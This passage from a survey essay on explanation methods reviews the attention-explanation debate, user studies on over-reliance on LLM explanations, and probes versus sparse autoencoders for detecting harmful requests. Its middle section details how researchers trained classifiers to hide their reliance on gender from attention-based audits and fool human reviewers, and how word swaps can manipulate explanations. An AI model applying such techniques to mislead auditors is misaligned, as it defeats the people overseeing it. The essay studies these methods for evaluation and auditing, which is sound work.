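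Jain and Wallace's better-known experiment replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the network put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output, and even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

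This shows that the same output is compatible with many ways of highlighting a text, but not that any trained network would produce the alternatives. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) bases its reply on that point. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned along with all its others, while Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if no other weights led to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one. They found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other importance measures convincing.

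They proposed their own tests, one of which gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets this lowered F1 by less than a point, so attention contributed little there and altering it on those datasets proves nothing. In another test, they trained a second network to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simple model that processes every word in isolation, to see which weights helped it more.

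| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes records | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. On records of anaemia patients, though, the alternative weights worked just as well. A word can also be informative about film reviews in general and still have little influence on the network's prediction for a particular review. The test therefore supports attention as a rough guide to the task, but not to individual predictions, which a reviewer needs to understand.

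*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful word scores should take them from attention when other methods exist for that purpose. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), expected the debate to continue for some time. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) altered the weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator. A developer looking for ideas can tolerate noise, but a reviewer who wants to rule out bias in a model has to rely on the absence of weight on "she", which noise makes hard to interpret.

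### Training a model to hide its evidence

Someone who wants a biased model to pass inspection can also produce that absence on purpose. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to produce misleading attention weights, which answers the objection that no real network would have such weights.

They took the surgeons and physicians from the biographies and kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong cue. They then listed the gender words, set $m_i = 1$ for each word on the list and $m_i = 0$ for every other word, and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

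$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

The sum is the share of attention that falls on gender words. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ when that share is one half and $0.01\lambda$ when it is one per cent. The penalty doesn't depend on how much gender words affect the output, so a model can have a low penalty and still use them.

| Model | Accuracy without gender words (%) | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on gender words (%) | With penalty, λ = 1: accuracy / attention on gender words (%) |
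|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing between words | 93.8 | 96.3 / 51.4 | 96.2 / 1.3 |
| Recurrent network | 93.3 | 96.4 / 50.3 | 96.7 / below 0.01 |
| BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 / 13.9 | 97.2 / below 0.001 |

BERT has many attention components working in parallel, and the table gives their average. An auditor might check them one by one, so Pruthi and colleagues also penalised whichever component gave gender words the most weight. The highest weight any component gave those words fell from 99.7 per cent to below 0.001, again with no loss of accuracy.

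The evidence that these models still use gender is that they score two or three percentage points higher in accuracy than models without the gender words. A second task gives clearer evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, no model scored above about 73 per cent. With the pronouns and the penalty, every model scored over 99 per cent, even though attention on the pronouns fell below one per cent under the stronger penalty.

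The models did this in different ways. The recurrent network copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero, it still got more than 99 per cent of the Wikipedia biographies right. The network without mixing could not copy information between words, and its accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer. A word contributes $\alpha_i h_i$ to the sum, so a weight forty times smaller has the same effect if the vector is forty times longer.

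Mathew and colleagues also trained their hate speech models' attention to match annotators' highlights, so the match could improve without any change in the evidence the models used. Kennedy and colleagues instead penalised the change in a model's output when a group name is removed, and a model can't avoid this penalty by moving information to a neighbouring word.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed the recurrent network's predictions, with words highlighted according to attention, to three graduate students who knew nothing of the project. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of those from the model trained with the penalty. They rated the second model's misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. A version trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also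 hid the gender words but scored only 1.00, because it usually put all its weight on one uninformative word. The penalty leaves attention on words like "medicine", which makes the highlights believable. The sample was tiny and none of the students was a professional auditor, but an auditor with only these highlights would have had no more evidence than they did.

### Changing the highlights by changing the text

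Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, who had to control the model's training, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) changed only a few words of the input in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. Their program masks each word in turn to find the ones that most influence the explanation. It then tries substitutes with the same part of speech from a synonym list and picks the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label.

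In a news item about an American air base in Romania, the program changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The classifier still labelled the item as world news, with its confidence falling only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new word scores was −0.07. In a film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" helped lower the correlation to 0.18. Ivankay and colleagues tested attention and two gradient-based methods on six kinds of network and five datasets, and found all of them vulnerable. The substitutions often worked on networks other than the one used to find them.

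None of the five datasets contained biographies, and searching for the worst substitution reveals little about how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect. A changed explanation may also be correct, because the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way, and a faithful method should report that difference. A reviewer can't tell by looking whether a changed explanation is right or wrong, so a few highlighted examples are poor evidence about a model, particularly if the vendor picked them.

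### Faithful highlights and the people who read them

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested what happens when the highlights are accurate. They recruited 600 lay people and paid a bonus for correct answers. Each participant read 14 biographies and used a classifier's recommendation to help decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher.

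The researchers trained two classifiers on separate vocabularies. One used only words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". Both classifiers add up word weights, so LIME's highlights could show fairly well which words they used. One group of participants saw highlights from the job-word classifier, another saw those from the gender-word classifier, and a third saw none. The researchers chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed, so everyone received the same recommendations.

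| Recommendation | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, "teacher" | 3 | 3 |
| Woman, "professor" | 1 | 0 |
| Man, "teacher" | 1 | 0 |
| Man, "professor" | 3 | 3 |

Neither kind of highlight made participants more accurate or better at spotting wrong recommendations. But in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants overrode the classifier more often when the highlights showed gender words, by 4.5 percentage points. Participants who saw gender words highlighted labelled more women as professors, correctly or not. Those who saw job words highlighted followed the stereotype more often and labelled more men as professors, including men who were teachers.

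As a result, the gender words made decisions fairer by one common measure, the difference in error rates between men and women. Suppose a participant accepts every recommendation except two of the six that call a woman a teacher, and that one of these two women really is a teacher. The participant has corrected one error and made another, so 8 of the 14 answers are right, as before. But the share of women professors mistaken for teachers drops from 3 in 4 to 2 in 4, while for men it stays at zero. The share of women teachers mistaken for professors rises from zero to 1 in 3, which is closer to the men's 3 in 4. Both differences shrink although the participant has learned nothing about who is a professor. (The example is illustrative, but the experiment found this pattern.)

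Participants also rated the gender-word classifier as less fair. Those who gave low fairness ratings overrode more recommendations, but their overrides were no more accurate. The two classifiers were equally biased on these 14 biographies because they made identical recommendations. Although the job-word highlights were accurate, they made a stereotyped set of recommendations look sound.

Highlights show which words affected a score, but highlighting "research" doesn't establish whether someone is a professor. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, reports that explanations have often failed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and have sometimes made them worse at it. The task in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues was hard, because the recommendations were wrong six times in fourteen and the researchers had chosen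 difficult biographies. The participants were also judging individuals, not the model. A reviewer judging the model would have found the gender-word highlights useful, but would have been badly misled by the job-word highlights because they contained nothing suspicious.

### Testing what the model does

A reviewer can avoid the dispute over highlights by changing the gender words and checking whether and how the prediction changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their test biographies, swapped male and female pronouns and titles, and ran the classifiers again. Predictions changed for 5.5 per cent of biographies with the word-list classifier, 12.2 per cent with one based on averaged word vectors, and 4.6 per cent with the recurrent network. Of the women rappers whom the word-list classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7 per cent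 as models.

Pruthi and colleagues didn't run this test on their deceptive models, but it should expose them. If gender words add two or three points to a model's accuracy, some of its predictions must depend on those words, wherever it stores the information. The test also works without access to the network's internals, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

A classifier can pass the pronoun-swap test and still be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the test shows what the classifier would predict for the same text with different pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. That person's biography might differ in many other ways. The word-list classifier trained on stripped biographies would pass perfectly because it never learned a weight for "she", yet its errors still followed the gender balance of the occupations.

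The reviewer therefore also needs the gap between the classifier's recognition rates for men and women in each occupation, measured on biographies for which the gender and true occupation are known. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses a measure of this kind on the same biographies. The gap alone doesn't show what caused it. For example, men and women in the same occupation could have different specialities, some of which the classifier recognises better than others. The gap matters to a reviewer concerned about who gets overlooked, whatever its cause, but the reviewer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

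Highlights can still suggest what to test. De-Arteaga and colleagues found "husband" and "mother" by looking at attention, and few people would put those words on a first list of words to swap. A reviewer can swap "husband" for "wife" and measure the effect. The same method can be applied to other texts, such as clinical notes that mention a patient's ethnicity.

The classifiers in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but the swap test also works on a generative model that screens applicants, since it needs only the text and the model's answer. Such a model may give different answers to the same text, so the reviewer should run each version several times and check that answers differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs of one version. If the model also writes a reason for its choice, a reason that doesn't mention gender is no more proof that the model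 ignored gender than an attention map with no weight on "she".

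## Checking whether a claim is true: written reasons for readers and fact-checkers

Someone who asks a model whether a claim is true reads the model's reason mainly as evidence for or against the claim, whereas a fairness reviewer wants to know what the model relied on. A fact-checking system usually searches for documents, gives a verdict such as "true" or "false", and writes a few sentences in support. If the facts in those sentences are correct and settle the claim, the reader has learned whether it is true, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

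A lay reader has to decide what to believe, often about an unfamiliar subject and in only a minute or two. A professional fact-checker has to publish a verdict and defend it to readers who wanted a different one, and so has to check any reason a system gives before publishing it.

### Written reasons compared with search results

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether lay readers judge claims better with a written reason or with search results. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. One true claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons. They drew 200 claims, half true, and recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims with no time limit.

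One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program had ranked as most relevant. A third read a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. A fourth read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A fifth got both the paragraphs and the third group's explanation. GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims with the paragraphs and 59.5 per cent without them.

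People who saw only the claims were right 59 per cent of the time. The paragraphs raised this to 73 per cent and the one-sided explanation to 74, a difference well within chance. But people with the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, and people with the paragraphs took 2.5. (The ten paragraphs run to about 1,900 words, so most people must have skimmed them.) On these averages the written reason looks like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right:

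| What participants saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right (%) | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| One-sided explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87 | 43 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They accepted 65 per cent of the wrong verdicts and spent about as long on them as on the right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. People with the paragraphs also did worse on these claims, but so did people with no help, which suggests that the claims were harder.

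The people who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

One remedy is to show the paragraphs as well, so readers can check the explanation against them. Readers then took 2.7 minutes per claim, and their accuracy on claims with a wrong verdict rose only from 35 to 43 per cent, which could be chance (p = 0.15). Si and colleagues write in their introduction that showing both significantly reduced over-reliance, but their results don't support that. The experiment was also too small to rule out a reduction, since each participant saw only four or five claims with a wrong verdict.

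### Reasons for both sides

Showing people explanations both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance. Their accuracy on claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong rose from 35 to 56 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Readers who see two opposing explanations have no single verdict to adopt, so they have to compare them. In 42 per cent of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people said they had chosen the stronger explanation.

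Comparing the two explanations often works because it is harder to argue convincingly for a false answer. When asked to refute the claim about Neptune, GPT-3.5 argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited the planet because people had proposed future missions, and that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. Sometimes the model argued for the same answer whether it was asked to support the claim or refute it. In 27 per cent of the comments, people said they had chosen an answer that both explanations supported.

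But an explanation from GPT-3.5 could also rest on an invented fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he ranked third, the refuting one correctly put him fifth, and a reader with only these two texts could not tell which was right. On claims where the one-sided explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87 to 73 per cent when people saw both sides. People did slightly worse with two-sided explanations than with the plain paragraphs where GPT-3.5 had been right, and slightly better where it had been wrong, but neither difference was significant.

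A newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), gives similar results on a different task. 125 high school graduates each judged four right and four wrong answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They were unlikely to be able to solve these problems themselves. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

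| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| Explanation for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Explanations for and against | 68 | 47 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65 | 52 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76 | 55 |

Only the two-sided explanations clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of five or six points may be due to chance. People who saw the full trace also judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as those who saw the two-sided explanations.

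Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but it was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3 per cent, against 43.9 with a one-sided explanation). The one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers but even more right ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers were wrong. Whether that counts as harm depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with missing a right one.

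### Links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what else might alert a reader to a wrong answer. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right, and still in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. Most of those who avoided the error had checked a source, and some had noticed a contradiction.

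They then ran an experiment with 308 American adults, using yes-or-no and two-option questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers, prepared in advance with GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both, and some with neither.

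| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The explanations raised participants' agreement with the model whether its answer was right or wrong. Participants could barely tell good reasons from bad ones, rating the justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When the model was wrong, an explanation also raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47, again on a seven-point scale. In a different kind of test, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from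 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

With links, participants agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The difference between these two effects was significant, although the rise for right answers was not significant by itself. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people were right 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened at least one link, 24.2 per cent if they ignored the links and 19.5 per cent if there were none. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, which may explain part of that gap. Kim and colleagues had also checked that the linked pages were real and relevant, whereas products often supply worse ones. Some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible, which would make bad links harmful. Separately, a linked page may not be the one the model actually used.

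Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so people may have found the wrong answers to those questions easier to spot for other reasons.

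### When the model is usually right

For their point that explanations have not reliably helped people, Orgad and colleagues cite Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). The experiments with lay readers suggest why results vary so much. One-sided explanations mostly make people accept the verdict, so the average effect depends on how often the verdict is right. Si and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the size of this. If a share $p$ of the verdicts is right, readers can expect an accuracy of

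$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$$

with a one-sided explanation, and

$$0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

with the paragraphs. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.70. Below that, people do better with the paragraphs, and above it with the explanation. The table extends the calculation to the other conditions, assuming that people would respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in 2023.

| What readers see | Model right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
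|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 69 | 74 | 78 |
| One-sided explanation | 66 | 77 | 84 |
| Explanations for both sides | 66 | 70 | 72 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 69 | 78 | 85 |
| Verdict only, always accepted | 60 | 80 | 95 |

Better accuracy changes the balance for lay readers. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, two-sided explanations would cause far more mistakes than they prevented, because they make a correct verdict look like an open question. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about links. In their experiment, links alone protected people best against wrong answers, but adding an explanation gives better results overall if the model is much more accurate than its users. By their figures, adding one is better once the model is right about 57 per cent of the time.

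Under-reliance also becomes the larger problem. Participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected 13 per cent of the correct explanations, often because of something they thought they remembered. One participant had toured Alcatraz and wrongly remembered that a claim about the prison was true.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of better models, because people may not respond to their errors as they did to GPT-3.5's. Readers caught many of GPT-3.5's errors through contradictions, and a stronger model should contradict itself less. The claims it still gets wrong will also tend to be ones that readers can't judge. Even so, a reader who accepted every verdict from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would believe 5 wrong verdicts in 100, compared with about 14 for readers of GPT-3.5's explanations. The more serious worry is that 95 per cent accuracy on encyclopedia claims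 is little evidence of how well a model would judge a rumour that started this morning, which is more likely to be what someone wants to check.

### What fact-checkers need

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents in the summer of 2024. They asked each how they had checked a recent claim and what they would want automated tools to explain. The fact-checkers needed different explanations at different stages of their work. The last column of the table lists what researchers have proposed, much of which has never been built into a working tool.

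| Stage | What fact-checkers want explained | What existing methods offer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims to check | Little, perhaps the keywords that triggered a selection | Rankings; importance scores |
| Gathering evidence | Terms searched, sources checked, why each source is relevant and credible | Importance scores; highlighted parts of a text or image |
| Deciding on a verdict | Evidence used, steps of reasoning, causes of uncertainty | Highlights; rules; summaries of the evidence |
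| Writing the article | Enough detail for a reader to repeat the check | Highlights; free-text explanations |

When a tool only suggests claims to look at, a mistake does little harm, and most of the ten didn't care how it worked. They were much stricter about evidence. They wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the person who made the statement, and they avoided news reports because those already contain someone's interpretation. Automated systems mostly rely on Wikipedia, news articles or existing fact-checks. The explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment would not meet this standard even when their verdicts were right, because all their evidence came from Wikipedia. Some methods produce an explanation by summarising an article that a fact-checker has already written about the claim, so they don't help with new claims.

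Many tools report their confidence as a percentage, which several interviewees found useless. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that 70 per cent with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as the key report coming from a scientist with many retracted papers.

Above all, the fact-checkers wanted to be able to repeat the work. Their own articles link to every source and tool so that readers can follow each step, and some avoid paid software because readers can't use it. An American journalist said the makers of one tool had explained it with a 20-page paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow even though she was fairly technical for a journalist. She would rather have known which posts the tool had searched, over what period, and which keywords it had filtered them by.

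But she worried that a tool that wrote such an account might be "hallucinating the methodology". Three others said they would accept an explanation that was easy to show to readers even if the tool didn't work that way. That seems risky in a published article, where a false account of the search would mislead anyone who tried to repeat it. A system that retrieves documents can avoid this problem by logging its queries and the pages it opened. The log accurately records the search, regardless of how the model then weighed the evidence.

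The interviews record what ten people said they wanted, which may differ from what would make them faster or more accurate. Warren and colleagues note that nearly all experiments on explained fact-checking have used lay people. They cite one in which free-text explanations helped lay people spot disinformation but didn't help journalists. Journalists may already know most of what such explanations contain, but professionals can still be misled, as physicians have been by wrong advice from models. Greater accuracy also matters less to a fact-checker than to a lay reader. A fact-checker who must defend every verdict in public has to check the 95 correct ones as well as the 5 wrong ones, so an explanation saves time only if it makes checking quicker.

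Sometimes the evidence needed for a verdict isn't available. The fact-checkers then phone an official or an academic, and if nobody can settle the matter, some of them publish the claim as unverifiable and set out what is known. A system forced to choose between "true" and "false" will still produce a verdict and a fluent reason for it. For these claims, the fact-checkers would need the system to report that the evidence is insufficient and specify what is missing, so that they know whom to call.

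## Detecting harmful requests from a model's internal features

An engineer who runs a chatbot may want to know, before the model answers, whether the user is asking for help with something harmful. A detector has to judge every message automatically, whereas a fact-checker can spend hours on one claim. Nobody will read an explanation for most of the messages, so the detector's usefulness depends on how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. An explanation method used for this job therefore competes with ordinary classifiers, which don't have to explain anything.

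The model has to process each request anyway, so a detector can use its activations with little extra computation. The simplest such detector is a linear probe. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make better detectors, because their features are supposed to match concepts people can understand.

### Two detectors built from the same activations

Both detectors start from a set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The engineer runs the language model on each prompt and stores the activation vector $h$ from one layer, often at the last token, where the activation can depend on the whole prompt.

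A linear probe gives a weight to each of the several thousand numbers in $h$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The engineer cannot read any meaning from the weights themselves.

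For the second detector, someone must already have trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, using a large amount of unlabelled text. The engineer passes each $h$ through it to get the feature list $f$, and then compares how active each feature $i$ is, on average, for the two kinds of prompt:

$$d_i = \left|\, \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over harmful prompts} - \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over harmless prompts} \,\right|$$

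The engineer keeps the $k$ features whose average activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, and trains a small classifier on only those features. Suppose a "weapons" feature averages 4.0 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, a "question mark" feature averages 0.0 and 1.2, and a "cooking" feature averages 0.1 and 0.9. With $k = 2$, the detector uses "weapons" and "question mark", and the engineer can immediately see that "question mark" has nothing to do with harm.

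The two detectors are similar in that each sparse autoencoder feature, like a linear probe, reads one direction in $h$. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. An ordinary probe's direction is fitted to the labelled prompts, whereas the autoencoder learns directions that help it reconstruct activations in general, so its directions are unlikely to fit the labels as well. The hope was that they would work better on new kinds of prompt, because a probe with thousands of weights can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts, while a detector limited to a few real concepts has less opportunity to do so.

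### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, reported that this hope had failed. They built detectors of harmful intent for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

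The training prompts combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions from a public dataset. To test the detectors on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers took prompts from other sources, including harmless ones that models often refuse because they look toxic. They also disguised some harmful requests and placed some harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, using different variants for the training and unfamiliar sets. The resulting data had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kinds, and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts.

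Smith and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single sparse autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. A combination of about twenty features fitted it and did almost perfectly on the validation prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

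One possible reason was that the autoencoders were trained on general text instead of conversations. Further training on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The researchers also trained linear probes on $\hat{h}$, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. With the original autoencoders, using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that a detector needs when the prompts change.

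Lost information may not be the whole explanation. Harmful intent might not reduce to a few simpler concepts, since it depends partly on what the people who write the labelling rules consider harmful. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, in which case choosing a few features doesn't protect against them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Because the linear probe scored 0.999, a sparse autoencoder could do little better than tie with it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this task doesn't require a sparse autoencoder than that harder tasks don't. A detector with a high score can also still raise many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest raises about ten false alarms for every correct one. Whether that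 is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests.

The features helped the researchers find a flaw in the data, a benefit the scores don't measure. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions while the harmless set included questions. The researchers then removed such formatting differences, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes, so the features may have contributed to the probe's better result.

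Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They called their own results disheartening but not enough to justify the decision alone, and cited other negative results from the same period. They planned to work on other subjects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive, and to keep sparse autoencoders as one tool among several. They speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. They expected that linear probes could already monitor the most capable models for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

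### The same comparison on 113 tasks

Sparse autoencoders might simply be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most of the experiments used the same Gemma model, and the core ones were repeated on a Llama model.

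They simulated an engineer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The engineer first chose among five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, the linear probe described above. They then added detectors built from 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features to the options and measured whether the selected method did better on test data. Selecting on validation data avoids the mistake of training many detectors and reporting whichever one happened to do well on the test. For noisy labels and changed inputs, where validation data would be a misleading guide to the best method, they compared one sparse autoencoder detector directly with logistic regression.

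| Condition | How the researchers created it | Effect of using sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful average gain |
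| Changed inputs | 8 tasks with, for example, translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

The features beat the standard methods on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for them on one biology-related dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 tasks, the features won 19.6 per cent of the time, but the competing classifiers still used only the last token. When they added to the comparison a classifier that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent, which means that more than half of the apparent gain had come from testing the features against weaker classifiers.

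Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* drew two good objections. One reader argued that even an ideal autoencoder, with a clean feature for every concept the model represents, might do worse in this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about whether features can help explain how a model computes. The researchers agreed that the results matter little to anyone who wants features only for discovery. But they had hoped features would have other uses too, and thought them much less useful in practice if they capture the model's concepts and not the ones people need. The other objection was that every task used the same layer. A concept might be concentrated in a few features at one layer and spread over many at another, which would hurt a detector limited to a few features more than a probe that can combine everything. The researchers agreed but doubted that this would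 make a big difference.

### Prompting, probing and steering

Instead of flagging a request, the model's maker can try to change how the model responds. One way is steering, which means altering a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears more or less in its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well methods detect 500 concepts in text and steer a model to include them. A language model wrote most of the texts and rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction, and containing the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores zero on any one gets zero overall. The table gives averages over two sizes of Gemma model.

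| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
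| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning. The linear probe was one of the worst ways to steer, even though it was among the best detectors. This fits the limit noted in the first section, that probes can find information the model doesn't use. Even with a good detector of harmful requests, pushing the activations the other way may not make the answers safe.

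Detection by counting words scored 0.914, so the generated texts must have been fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary. Real requests may not be, so the detection scores may not hold for them.

### Why a feature's label can mislead

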